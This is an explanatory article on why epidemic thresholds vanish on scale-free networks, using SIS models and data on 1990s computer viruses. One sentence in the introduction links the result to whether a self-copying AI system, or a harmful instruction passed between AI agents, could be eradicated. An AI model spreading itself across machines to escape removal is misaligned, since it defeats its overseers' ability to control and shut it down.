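# Vanishing epidemic thresholds on scale-free networks and the persistence of computer viruses

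## The basic model of an infection on a network

An epidemic threshold is the level of infectiousness below which an infection dies out quickly and above which it can persist. The idea comes from the mathematical study of human disease, and computer scientists and physicists later applied it to computer viruses, with machines in place of people. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani reported, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, that in a standard model the threshold falls to zero on networks where a few machines have very many connections. They offered this as the reason the computer viruses of the 1990s stayed rare yet survived for months or years. Other researchers have since proved parts of the result, corrected other parts, and questioned whether real networks have the required shape. The result also bears on the newer question of whether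 anyone could eradicate an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine, or a harmful instruction that AI agents pass to one another.

### Nodes, links and hubs

A network consists of nodes and links. For a computer virus, a node is a machine and a link is a path along which the virus can pass, such as a regular exchange of files. The degree k of a node is its number of links. The degree distribution P(k) is the fraction of nodes with degree k.

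An office might have eight computers, one of which is a server that exchanges files with the other seven. Two of those seven also exchange files with each other. The server has degree 7, the two machines with the extra link have degree 2, and the remaining five have degree 1, so P(1) = 5/8, P(2) = 2/8 and P(7) = 1/8. A node like the server, whose degree is far above the average, is a hub. The office has eight links, and each link adds one to the degree of two machines, so the average degree ⟨k⟩ is 16/8 = 2.

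The same eight links could instead form a ring, in which each computer exchanges files only with the machine on either side. The average degree would still be 2, but there would be no hub. The two networks differ in their second moment, ⟨k²⟩, the average of the squared degrees. It is 4 for the ring and (49 + 4 + 4 + 5)/8 = 7.75 for the office with the server. The server alone contributes 49 of the 62 in that sum.

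If links connect pairs of nodes at random, most nodes have a degree close to the average, and large hubs are practically absent. Albert-László Barabási, in the textbook *Network Science*, compares such a network to a highway map, where no city has hundreds of highways. By contrast, on a map of air routes, most airports have a few flights and a handful, like Chicago, have a great many.

Networks like the airline network often have a degree distribution close to a power law, P(k) ∝ k^(−γ), where the degree exponent γ sets how fast large degrees become rare. With γ = 2.5, nodes become about 5.7 times rarer each time the degree doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Degrees vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to the degree of a node picked at random. These networks are called scale-free because they lack a typical degree. The exponent γ usually lies between 2 and 3.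 Barabási calculates that in a web of a trillion documents with an average of 4.6 incoming links each, the expected number of documents with at least 100 links is effectively zero if linking is random, but about four billion if degrees follow a power law with γ = 2.1.

### Why the second moment grows without limit

For a power law with γ between 2 and 3, the average degree is an ordinary finite number, while ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows. Newman gives the integrals in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Treat the degree as a continuous quantity with smallest value m. The distribution is then

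P(k) = (γ − 1) m^(γ−1) k^(−γ), for k ≥ m.

To find the average, multiply by k and integrate. The integrand falls off as k^(1−γ), and for γ above 2 that is fast enough for the total to converge, to

⟨k⟩ = m (γ − 1)/(γ − 2).

For the second moment, multiply by k² instead. The integrand now falls off only as k^(2−γ), and up to a largest degree K the integral comes to

⟨k²⟩ = (γ − 1) m^(γ−1) × [K^(3−γ) − m^(3−γ)]/(3 − γ).

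For γ below 3, the exponent of K is positive, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as K increases. At γ = 3, it grows as the logarithm of K, which is slower but still without limit. Above 3, it approaches a finite value.

K itself depends on the number of nodes, N. The fraction of nodes with degree above K is (K/m)^(−(γ−1)). The largest hub sits roughly where that fraction equals one node in N, which gives K ≈ m N^(1/(γ−1)). A larger network therefore has larger hubs, and the squares of their degrees outweigh their rarity. Taking γ = 2.5 and m = 2 as an example:

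| Nodes N | Largest degree K | ⟨k⟩ | ⟨k²⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 200 | 5.4 | 110 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 5.9 | 1,200 |
| 1 billion | 2,000,000 | 6.0 | 12,000 |

A network in which every node had exactly six links would have ⟨k²⟩ = 36 at any size.

The divergence occurs only in an infinite network. Real networks are finite, and physical limits cap how many links a machine can have, but the effect is still large. Barabási's sample of the web, mapped in 1998, has 325,729 documents with an average of 4.6 incoming links, and the second moment for incoming links is 1,546. The most popular document has 10,721 incoming links and alone accounts for nearly a quarter of the second moment.

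### Infection, recovery and reinfection

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model, in which each node is either susceptible or infected. An infected node infects each susceptible neighbour at rate ν per link, so a susceptible node with three infected neighbours becomes infected at rate 3ν. An infected node recovers at rate δ, regardless of its neighbours' states, and immediately becomes susceptible again. Because the recovery rate is constant, the time a node stays infected varies randomly around an average of 1/δ.

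Whether the infection persists depends only on the ratio of the two rates, λ = ν/δ, called the effective spreading rate. If a virus crosses a given link at a rate of 0.05 per day and owners clean their machines at a rate of 0.2 per day, λ is 0.25. Doubling both rates would only make everything happen twice as fast, so most papers set δ = 1 and measure time in units of the average duration of an infection.

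The 2001 letter states the infection rule slightly differently, with a susceptible node becoming infected at rate ν if it has any infected neighbours, regardless of how many. The two rules are nearly equivalent when infections are rare, because few nodes then have more than one infected neighbour. The letter's equations, however, use the rate per link, as does most later work.

In the related SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered), a node that recovers stays immune. An SIR infection always dies out because it uses up the nodes it can infect, so the main question is how far it spreads first. An SIS infection can keep circulating through the same nodes. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani defend using SIS for computer viruses because protection depends on users' habits, and someone who doesn't scan an attachment with antivirus software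 can catch the same virus again. But a computer whose owner has permanently patched the security hole behaves like a recovered node in the SIR model.

### The threshold when all nodes are alike

Suppose every node has about ⟨k⟩ links, and let the prevalence ρ be the fraction of nodes infected. Recovery removes infected nodes at rate δρ. New infections strike the susceptible fraction, 1 − ρ. Each susceptible node has ⟨k⟩ links, a fraction ρ of those links lead to infected neighbours, and each of these transmits at rate ν. Dividing through by δ gives

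dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ).

This is a mean-field equation: it replaces the actual neighbours of each node with an average over the whole network. While ρ is small, the factor 1 − ρ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (λ⟨k⟩ − 1)ρ. The infection grows exponentially if λ⟨k⟩ exceeds 1 and shrinks exponentially if it falls short. The epidemic threshold is therefore

λc = 1/⟨k⟩.

Above the threshold λc, growth slows as susceptible neighbours become scarcer, and stops when new infections balance recoveries. Setting dρ/dt to zero gives the steady prevalence, ρ = (λ − λc)/λ.

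In a network with ⟨k⟩ = 6, λc is 1/6, or about 0.167. At λ = 0.1, the infected fraction shrinks at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. If 10,000 machines out of a million are infected at the start, the expected number falls to one after about 23 average infection times. At λ = 0.25, a small outbreak grows at a rate of 0.5 at first, doubling every 1.4 units of time, and levels off when a third of all machines are infected. At that point, a third of the network recovers per unit of time and the same fraction, 0.25 × 6 × 1/3 × 2/3, becomes infected. If half the machines are infected at the start, recoveries outnumber new infections and the prevalence drops to a third.

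Prevalence rises steeply above the threshold. If λ were only 10 per cent above λc, the share of infected machines would settle at 9 per cent.

Epidemiologists usually express the same condition through the reproduction number R, the average number of nodes that one infected node goes on to infect. In an otherwise healthy network, an infected node transmits along ⟨k⟩ links at rate ν for an average time 1/δ, so R = λ⟨k⟩. The threshold is R = 1. In the two cases above, R is 0.6 and 1.5. As the infection spreads, some links lead to nodes that are already infected, and R falls to λ⟨k⟩(1 − ρ). In the steady state at λ = 0.25, this is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so each infected node infects one other on average.

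### How far off the simple threshold is

The formula 1/⟨k⟩ somewhat underestimates the epidemic threshold for the model as defined here. A newly infected node caught the infection from a neighbour that is probably still infected, so the link between them can't spread the infection further. The mean-field equation ignores this because it treats the states of neighbours as independent.

Simulations show the size of the error. Ferreira, da Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Metastable localization of diseases in complex networks*, simulated the model in continuous time on random networks of up to two billion nodes, each with exactly six links, and found a threshold of 0.2026. The error is larger when nodes have fewer links, because the wasted link is a larger share of the total. For three links per node, the formula gives 0.333, which Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary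 distribution for the SIS model on networks*, compare with a simulated threshold of about 0.545. They also describe the pair approximation, a standard refinement that tracks the joint state of two linked nodes. On a network where every node has k links, it gives a threshold of 1/(k − 1), which is 0.2 for six links and 0.5 for three. No exact solution of the SIS model exists, even for nodes in a single line.

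An earlier simulation agrees much better with the simple formula. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran the model on randomly rewired networks with an average degree of 6 and found a threshold of 0.1643 ± 0.01. Their nodes all changed state together in discrete steps, with the recovery probability set to 1, so a node that passes on the infection has recovered by the next step and can be reinfected by the neighbor it infected. This probably explains most of the gap between their figure and 0.2026.

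In the worked example, λ = 0.1 is below the threshold and λ = 0.25 is above it by all of these estimates. But the pair approximation gives a prevalence at λ = 0.25 of about 23 per cent of machines instead of a third.

### Zero is a state the infection cannot leave

In the SIS model, a node can catch the infection only from an infected neighbour, so once the last infected node has recovered, the network stays healthy for good. Physicists call this an absorbing state. It exists at every value of λ, even far above the threshold.

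An infection can die out by chance even when R is above 1. Consider one infected machine with six healthy neighbours at λ = 0.25. It recovers at rate 1 and transmits at a total rate of 1.5, so the probability that it recovers before infecting anyone is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent. Any machines it does infect can also recover before passing the infection on. In a large, well-mixed population, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out early with probability 1/R, which is two-thirds here.

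An established infection is far less likely to die out, because many nodes would have to recover with few new infections in between. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, point out that in a finite network this eventually happens, whatever the value of λ. The steady prevalence of the mean-field equation is therefore long-lasting but not permanent in such a network, and the threshold separates infections that vanish quickly from those that may outlast any practical period of observation.

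This holds only while every new infection comes from another node in the network. If someone restores an old backup that contains the virus, or a machine outside the network still carries it, the infection can start again even when no node is infected.

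## Computer viruses of the 1990s: rare but long-lived

According to the threshold model, a virus should either die out or become common. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began checking this against real viruses around 1990, when most viruses still spread on diskettes that people carried between personal computers.

*Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) divides the PC viruses of the decade into three classes. A file virus attaches itself to an application, such as a game. When someone runs the application, the virus's code runs first, stays in memory and copies itself into other applications. A boot virus sits in the boot sector, the part of a diskette or hard disk that a computer runs when it starts up, and infects other diskettes put into the drive. A macro virus copies itself from document to document as a macro, a script that a word processor runs to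 automate tasks. People exchange documents more often than programs, so macro viruses spread faster. Concept, the first macro virus to circulate, appeared in Microsoft Word documents in late 1995 and within two years was the most common virus in the world.

### IBM's model and measurements

Kephart and White published their first epidemic model in 1991. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, describe it as an SIS model on a random network with directed links, because software flows mostly from dealers and distributors to users. Kephart and White studied sparse networks, where each machine has only a few contacts, and local ones, where two machines that exchange software with a third are likely to exchange it with each other. On sparser networks, infections spread more slowly and more often failed to take hold.

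Comparing the model with reality required knowing how many computers had viruses, and surveys were a poor guide. Kephart and White (1992), in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, estimated that press reports of one industry survey had exaggerated the problem about a thousandfold, because journalists mistook the share of organisations that had encountered a virus for the share of computers that had.

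IBM instead recorded incidents as they happened in a fixed group of large organisations, which by 1995 had several hundred thousand PCs. An incident begins when a virus enters an organisation from outside and includes every machine it infects before staff remove it. In 1991 the average incident involved 1.6 PCs, and in 80 per cent of incidents the virus infected at most one. These organisations were therefore below the epidemic threshold, meaning that a virus that got in could not sustain itself there. If viruses hardly spread internally, nearly every incident is a new arrival, so the rate of incidents should rise and fall with the number of infected machines elsewhere and can be used to track it.

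In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1 per cent of the PCs caught a virus from outside. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, still put the rate at about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter. Most viruses barely spread. IBM had collected more than 700 by early 1992 but had seen only 15 to 20 per cent of them in real incidents, and most of those only once or twice. Ten viruses caused 69 per cent of the incidents in 1991.

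The viruses that did succeed grew slowly. A typical one increased roughly linearly for about a year, then levelled off. Exponential forecasts were too high even for all viruses combined. Kephart and White fitted an exponential curve to the incidents of the first three quarters of 1990 and found a doubling time of 4.7 months, which implied a ninefold increase by the end of 1991, but the actual increase was 2.5-fold.

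Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attributed the slow growth to local exchange. If a machine's few contacts deal mostly with one another, most machines nearby are soon infected, and the virus can spread only at the edge of the cluster. To explain the low infection rate inside well-protected businesses, they proposed a "kill signal", in which finding a virus on one machine prompts checks of neighbouring machines. The warning follows the same links as the virus, so it reaches the machines most likely to be infected. They also judged that many viruses were below the epidemic threshold, which would help explain why most known viruses never appeared in an incident.

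The kill signal could explain why viruses were rare in a well-run company. But they also seemed to be rare outside such companies, where they did persist.

### The fine-tuning problem

In 1995 the IBM group thought its models explained the major features of virus spread, but two years later it was less satisfied. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues reported that in computer simulations sparse sharing lowered the level at which a virus settled, "but not by enough to explain the data".

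White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, described the difficulty using the mean-field formula for the steady prevalence, ρ = 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. Solving for R gives R = 1/(1 − ρ).

A virus that persists on one machine in 1,000 must therefore have an R of 1.001. With an R of 5, a value IBM used in one simulation, it would persist on 80 per cent of machines. A virus can survive indefinitely without ever exceeding one machine in 1,000 only if its R is between 1 and 1.001.

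One virus might have an R in that range by luck, but many are unlikely to. R depends on how the virus copies itself, how visible its symptoms are, how often people swap disks and how many of them run antivirus software. These factors differ from virus to virus, and nothing in the model makes R tend towards 1. White called the coincidence "too remarkable to believe" and concluded that something was wrong with the model.

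White also argued from the number of viruses that fail. A virus released on a single machine again has a 1 − 1/R chance of escaping early extinction, so if very few viruses spread widely, R must be barely above 1. This argument is weaker, because a virus with an R of 0.5 would also fail to spread, and Kephart and White had already suggested that many viruses were below the threshold.

The main argument depends on prevalence being low, and estimates of it vary widely. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, drawing on earlier studies, put it at about one computer in 1,000 or less. But IBM's figures came from organisations with better defences than most. The National Computer Security Association (NCSA, 1997) surveyed 300 respondents responsible for about 729,000 desktop computers and estimated that viruses infected 33 machines per 1,000 each month, up from about ten in 1996. Converted to a quarterly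 rate, the 1997 figure is roughly a hundred times the one IBM reported in 1995. The arrival of the Concept virus between the two studies may explain part of the gap, and so may the difference between counting incidents and counting machines.

With the higher figure, if each infection lasted a month and a single virus caused all of them, prevalence would be about 3.3 per cent and R would be 1.034. That is a less extreme coincidence than an R of 1.001, but many different viruses would still all need an R this close to 1 at the same time.

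White considered a possible explanation that required no new model of contacts. The formula applies only once a virus has levelled off, and perhaps something, such as a new operating system, always intervened before that happened. Concept was still growing at the start of 1997, when the NCSA survey recorded about 5,400 reports a month, up from about 1,900 a month in the first half of 1996. But IBM had seen other viruses level off. The file virus Jerusalem held steady through 1991, and the boot virus Form reached a plateau at about the same level by the end of 1994.

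### How long viruses survived

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani added evidence on virus lifetimes, using the monthly tables from February 1996 to March 2000 in *Virus Bulletin*, a British magazine about computer viruses. According to Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* (1996), the tables include only confirmed reports, some sent directly to the magazine and others passed on by companies.

The two physicists sorted 814 viruses into boot, file and macro viruses. For each group they calculated the survival probability P_s(t), the fraction of viruses still alive t months after their first appearance. In all three groups it drops sharply in the first two months, which Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani took as a sign that only a small percentage of viruses cause a significant outbreak. After that it declines exponentially:

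P_s(t) ∝ e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the characteristic lifetime. They found a τ of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses. With a τ of 14 months, half the viruses that get past the initial drop are still around about ten months later, and about one in seven after 28 months.

Antivirus companies usually released a remedy within days or weeks of the first report, so the lack of a remedy can't explain such long lifetimes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that survival depended more on how people protected their machines than on how quickly a remedy appeared. In *The Role of Connectivity Patterns in Computer Virus Spreading*, Vespignani gives the example of ILoveYou, an email worm released in 2000 that was still on the list of circulating viruses two years later.

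The long lifetimes make the fine-tuning problem worse. A virus that lasts far longer than it takes to spread or to be removed should have an effective spreading rate λ well above the threshold, but the low prevalence requires λ to be almost exactly at the threshold.

### Weaknesses in the survival curves

The analysis counted only viruses that appeared and disappeared within the 50-month window, which leaves out the longest-lived. Tequila and Form, for example, appeared too early to be counted. IBM had encountered Tequila by 1991, Virus Bulletin (1995) included it in its table for January 1995, and Virus Bulletin still listed it in 1998. Form, first seen in 1990, was among the most frequently reported viruses of 1996.

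A simple calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose new viruses appear at a steady rate and each has the same constant chance of disappearing in any month. If their true average lifetime is 14 months, those that appear and disappear within a 50-month window last about 9 months on average. If the true average is 50 months, those inside the window last about 14. However long the true lifetime, the average inside the window can't exceed 16.7 months, a third of the window's length. This calculation can't correct the published figures directly, because they come from fitting the tails of the curves, but it suggests that the 14-month figure could be far too low. The effect is smaller for file viruses, since a true average of 9 months would appear as about 7. The bias strengthens the claim that viruses were long-lived but makes the particular numbers unreliable.

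The data also count reports of viruses, not infections. A virus "dies" in the analysis when reports of it stop, and the monthly tables are based on few reports. For July 1996, Virus Bulletin (1996) listed 44 reports of Concept as 14.2 per cent of the total, which implies about 310 reports of all viruses worldwide. For October, it listed 60 reports of one variant of Form as 8.4 per cent, which implies about 710. A virus that generated one report every two months on average would be missing from about 60 per cent of the monthly tables while still circulating. A virus reported only once would contribute to the sharp initial drop, whether or not it had died out.

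Reports also depend on how hard people look. In early 1992, newspapers and television warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March. White, Kephart and Chess found that reports of all kinds of viruses soared in the two weeks before that date because so many people were checking their machines. These users found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo.

The magazine also names viruses inconsistently. Its list for 1996 has separate entries for Form and Form.A, for SheHas and She_Has, and for Empire.Monkey.B and Empire_Monkey.B. Unless an analyst merges such entries, a change of spelling looks like one virus disappearing and another appearing.

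The tables give each virus's share of all reports, so they can't show what fraction of computers had it. The evidence for low prevalence therefore comes from studies such as IBM's, and the fine-tuning argument doesn't depend on the survival curves.

The decay is exponential whenever each surviving virus has the same chance of disappearing in any month, whatever the cause, so its shape is weak evidence of how viruses spread. A τ of 14 months corresponds to a chance of about 7 per cent a month. The initial drop is also weak evidence, since the ordinary threshold model also predicts that many outbreaks will end while only a few machines are infected.

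Some viruses disappeared because computers changed, which had little to do with the network. Jerusalem declined after 1991, and IBM recorded only five incidents of it in 1994. White, Kephart and Chess traced the decline of file viruses to Windows 3.0 and 3.1, which often failed to start on a machine with a file virus in memory, so users had to remove the infection even if they didn't know it was there. Stoned, which started on 5.25-inch diskettes, could copy itself only to diskettes in a computer's first drive, and it declined as manufacturers switched that drive to the 3.5-inch size. By 1997, early in the period that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, Windows 95 was driving out boot viruses as Windows 3.0 and 3.1 had driven out file viruses. The lifetime of 14 months may therefore partly reflect how quickly people replaced their operating systems.

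Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that all three groups of viruses very likely spread on networks with the same kind of hubs as the internet, because their curves showed the same pattern. But a constant chance of disappearing would produce the same exponential tail on a network without hubs. The better reason to consider hubs is that they might allow a virus to persist at low prevalence even if its spreading rate is not finely tuned.

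## How the threshold disappears on a scale-free network

The threshold 1/⟨k⟩ comes from an equation in which every machine has the average number of links and the same chance of infection. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani kept the SIS model but tracked machines of each degree separately, so that infection could have a different prevalence among hubs than among ordinary machines.

### A separate equation for each degree

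Let ρ_k be the infected fraction of the nodes that have k links. With the recovery rate set to 1, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani write

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ.

The first term represents recovery. In the second, 1 − ρ_k is the fraction of these nodes that are still susceptible. Each has k links, each link leads to an infected node with probability Θ, and an infected neighbour transmits at rate λ.

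In the steady state the two terms balance, which gives

ρ_k = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

The infected fraction therefore rises with degree. If λΘ is 0.001, about 0.3 per cent of nodes with three links are infected at any time, compared with half of those with 1,000 links.

It remains to find Θ. In the simpler model it equals the prevalence ρ, because all nodes are alike. Here it is larger, because links lead disproportionately to hubs. The office network with eight computers has eight links and so 16 link ends, seven of them at the server. Someone who picks a link at random and follows it in a random direction arrives at the server with probability 7/16, although the server is only one machine in eight. In general, the nodes of degree k own a share kP(k)/⟨k⟩ of all link ends, so a random link leads to a node of degree k with that probability. Averaging ρ_k with these weights gives

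Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρ_k.

This assumes that the degrees of linked nodes are unrelated, so that hubs are no more likely than other nodes to link to hubs. Substituting the steady-state ρ_k leaves one equation with a single unknown:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) × λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

### The threshold formula

Θ = 0 always solves this equation, and it describes a network with no infection. The infection can persist if there is another solution above zero. Plotted against Θ, the right-hand side starts at zero, rises, bends downwards and stays below 1. It meets the straight line Θ a second time only if it starts out steeper than that line. When Θ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the right-hand side is approximately λΘ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, so the condition is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1. The threshold is

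λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The 2001 letter analyzes a particular network without writing out this formula. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived it in general form later that year in *Immunization of complex networks*.

The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree of the node at the end of a random link. An infection travels along links, so this is also the average degree of the nodes it reaches early on, and λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ replaces λ⟨k⟩ as the reproduction number R. The ratio is 2 in the ring of eight computers and 3.875 in the office with the server, although the average degree is the same, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. Eight machines are far too few for mean-field theory to be accurate, but they show the direction of the effect. If every node has the same degree, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² and the threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ reduces to 1/⟨k⟩.

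Epidemiologists already knew that variation in the number of contacts lowers the threshold, as Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani acknowledge. Their new point was that on a scale-free network with γ between 2 and 3, λc tends to zero as the network grows, because ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit while ⟨k⟩ approaches a constant. In the earlier example with γ = 2.5 and an average degree of about 6, the formula gives a λc of 0.05 for a thousand nodes, 0.005 for a million and 0.0005 for a billion. If every node had six links, λc would be 0.167 at any size. A finite network therefore still has a small threshold, which Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002) worked out in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*.

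### Growing a network by preferential attachment

To calculate how common an infection would be, the two physicists needed a particular degree distribution. They took it from a model that Barabási and Albert proposed in 1999 in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. The network starts with a few nodes. At each step, one new node joins and makes m links to existing nodes, choosing each node with probability proportional to its current degree. This rule is called preferential attachment.

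The degree distribution follows from a short calculation. After t steps the network has about mt links and 2mt link ends. A node of degree k expects to gain m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links in the next step. A node that joined at step s with m links therefore has about m√(t/s) links at step t. With m = 3 and a million nodes, the hundredth node to join has about 300 links and the 250,000th has six. A node has more than k links if it joined before step m²t/k², and the fraction of nodes that did so is m²/k². Differentiating gives

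P(k) = 2m²k^(−3), for k ≥ m.

The exponent γ is 3 for every m, and the average degree is 2m. The preprint and published versions of the 2001 letter both give the distribution as 2m²/k^(−3), which would make large degrees more common than small ones. This is a misprint, and the calculation uses the correct form.

Barabási and Albert checked that the model needs both growth and preferential attachment. When new nodes chose their neighbours with equal probability, large degrees became exponentially rare. When they fixed the number of nodes and kept adding links preferentially, the power law appeared only at first, and the network would eventually have linked every node to every other.

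The idea had forerunners, including a 1976 model by Price that *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) cites. It also doesn't require new nodes to have information about which existing nodes are popular. Vazquez (2026) points out in *Local network growth* that picking a node at random and linking to one of its neighbours already favours high degrees, because a link is more likely to lead to a hub. The same reason applies to Θ.

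### The prevalence formula

With this distribution, and treating the degree as continuous, the equation for Θ becomes

Θ = mλΘ ∫ dk/[k(1 + λΘk)],

where the integral runs from m to infinity. The integrand equals 1/k − λΘ/(1 + λΘk), so the integral is ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ)). Dividing both sides by Θ leaves

1 = mλ ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ)),

and solving for Θ gives

Θ = 1/[mλ(e^(1/(mλ)) − 1)].

This is positive for every λ above zero, so there is no threshold. The prevalence is the average of ρ_k over all nodes, this time weighted by P(k) alone. The same kind of integral gives ρ = 2mλΘ(1 − Θ). When λ is small, Θ is small too and the −1 in the denominator hardly matters, so

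ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(mλ)).

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used m = 3, which makes the average degree 6. The short formula then gives a prevalence of about 7 per cent at λ = 0.1, 0.25 per cent at λ = 0.05 and 0.003 per cent at λ = 0.03. All three values are below 0.167, so in the simple model of a network where every node has six links the infection would die out each time. The full solution, ρ = 2mλΘ(1 − Θ), also covers larger values of λ:

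| λ | Preferential attachment, m = 3 | Six links per node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.003% | dies out |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | dies out |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | dies out |
| 0.25 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 67% |

Hubs make the most difference to weak infections. A strong infection spreads slightly less well on the scale-free network, because most nodes there have fewer than six links.

At λ = 0.05, a machine with three links would infect at most 0.15 others on average before recovering. If all machines were like that, the infection would die out quickly. But according to the equations, about 30 per cent of machines with 1,000 links and 81 per cent of those with 10,000 are infected at any given time, compared with 0.13 per cent of those with three. Most machines are healthy nearly all the time and occasionally catch the infection from one of these highly connected hubs.

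### What the simulations tested

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also simulated the model on networks grown by preferential attachment, with 1,000 to 8.5 million nodes. They infected half the nodes at the start, updated all nodes together in discrete steps, and waited for the infected fraction to settle. They averaged each result over at least 100 starting configurations on at least ten different networks, including only the infections that survived.

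As predicted, the prevalence fell in proportion to e^(−C/λ) as λ decreased. It was the same for all the network sizes plotted, from 100,000 nodes upwards, whereas near an ordinary threshold it would have varied with size. The fraction of infected nodes at each degree also followed the predicted form.

The agreement is less exact for the constant C. The theory predicts 1/C = m = 3, and the simulations gave 2.5. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani called this good agreement, but because C is in an exponent, replacing 3 with 2.5 would cut the prevalence at λ = 0.05 to about a quarter of the predicted value if nothing else in the formula changed.

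The difference may come from the infection rule. Under the rule stated in the letter, a node with one infected neighbour is infected at the same rate as a node with many, whereas in the equations the rate grows with the number of infected neighbours. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani treat the two rules as equivalent at low prevalence, which is reasonable for ordinary nodes but not for hubs. At λ = 0.05, Θ is about 0.0085, so a hub with 1,000 links has eight or nine infected neighbours on average and is infected eight or nine times as fast under the equations as under the stated rule. Redoing the mean-field calculation with the stated rule gives ρ ≈ 3λe^(−1/(mλ)). Fitting e^(−C/λ) to this expression over the plotted range would give a 1/C of about 2.4, close to the measured 2.5. So the simulations probably followed the stated rule and tested a slightly different model from the one in the equations.

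The plotted results cover values of λ from about 0.045 to 0.14, so the figure of 0.003 per cent at λ = 0.03 is an extrapolation, and it would be hard to test directly. According to the equations, a node needs about 200,000 links to be infected half the time at that spreading rate, and preferential attachment with m = 3 produces hubs that large only in networks of several billion nodes.

Simulations that start with half the network infected show whether an established infection can persist, but not whether a new one would take hold. In separate runs from a single infected node, the average number of infected nodes on the scale-free network grew as a power of time, whereas on the network without large hubs it grew faster than any power. The letter connects this result with the slow growth of real viruses. But Kephart and White had already explained that growth by local exchange of disks, so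 slow growth alone doesn't show that hubs are the cause.

### The exact prevalence is larger

The equation for ρ_k is still a mean-field equation, even though it distinguishes between degrees. It keeps each node's number of links but replaces its actual neighbours with a random draw from the whole network. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain that this describes a network whose links rearrange themselves much faster than the infection spreads. The equation ignores the way a hub on a fixed network infects its neighbours and then catches the infection back from them.

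Mathematicians have since worked out the prevalence without this approximation, using the per-link rule. Can (2015), in *Metastability for the contact process on the preferential attachment graph*, proved that for small λ on large networks it lies between two constant multiples of

λ³/|log λ|.

This prevalence is above zero for every positive λ, so the central claim still holds, but it is not exponentially small. When λ falls from 0.02 to 0.01, prevalence falls by a factor of 17 million under the 2001 formula (with m = 3) and by a factor of about nine under Can's expression. The theorem applies only when λ is small enough, and it doesn't give the values of the constants, so it can't replace the percentages in the table.

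If the simulations followed the letter's rule, they would not have revealed the discrepancy. Under that rule, many infected neighbours are no more likely to infect a hub than one is, so the hub can't easily catch the infection back from them.

### Other degree exponents

The same mean-field calculation works for other power laws. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the outcome depends on γ as follows:

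| Degree exponent | Threshold λc | Prevalence just above the threshold is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) |
| 3 | 0 | e^(−1/(mλ)) |
| Between 3 and 4 | (γ − 3)/[m(γ − 2)] | (λ − λc)^(1/(γ−3)) |
| Above 4 | (γ − 3)/[m(γ − 2)] | λ − λc |

With γ = 3.5 and m = 3, for example, the threshold is 1/9, and the prevalence grows as the square of the distance above it. An infection just past the threshold is therefore rarer than on a network of similar nodes, where the growth is linear. Above γ = 4, the growth is linear on scale-free networks too.

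Mountford, Valesin and Yao (2011), in *Metastable Densities for the Contact Process on Power Law Random Graphs*, found the exact powers of λ that describe prevalence on networks with random links and at least three links per node. The mean-field power is correct for γ up to 2.5. For γ between 2.5 and 3, prevalence falls roughly as λ^(2γ−3), so at γ = 2.75 it falls roughly as λ^2.5 rather than the mean-field λ⁴. Above 3, mean-field theory wrongly predicts a nonzero threshold. On a fixed network the threshold vanishes there too, as *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) also argues.

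These results expose a gap in the 2001 argument. The letter presents the "exponentially small prevalence" as particularly relevant to the internet, but the exponential formula applies to γ = 3, and the letter gives the internet an exponent of about 2.5. At that value, both the mean-field calculation and the exact mathematics give a prevalence proportional to λ². With an average degree of 6, the mean-field prevalence at λ = 0.05 is about 5 per cent, some twenty times as high as with preferential attachment.

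### How far this solves the virus puzzle

White objected that, in the standard model, a virus can be rare but persistent only if R is barely above 1. If every machine has six links, a prevalence between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 requires λ to be just above 0.167, in a range less than 0.1 per cent wide. In the 2001 formula with m = 3, the same prevalences correspond to values of λ from 0.034 to 0.044, a spread of 30 per cent. At γ = 2.5, the largest λ that gives a prevalence in this range is about three times the smallest. Viruses can therefore differ noticeably in infectiousness and still all persist at low prevalence.

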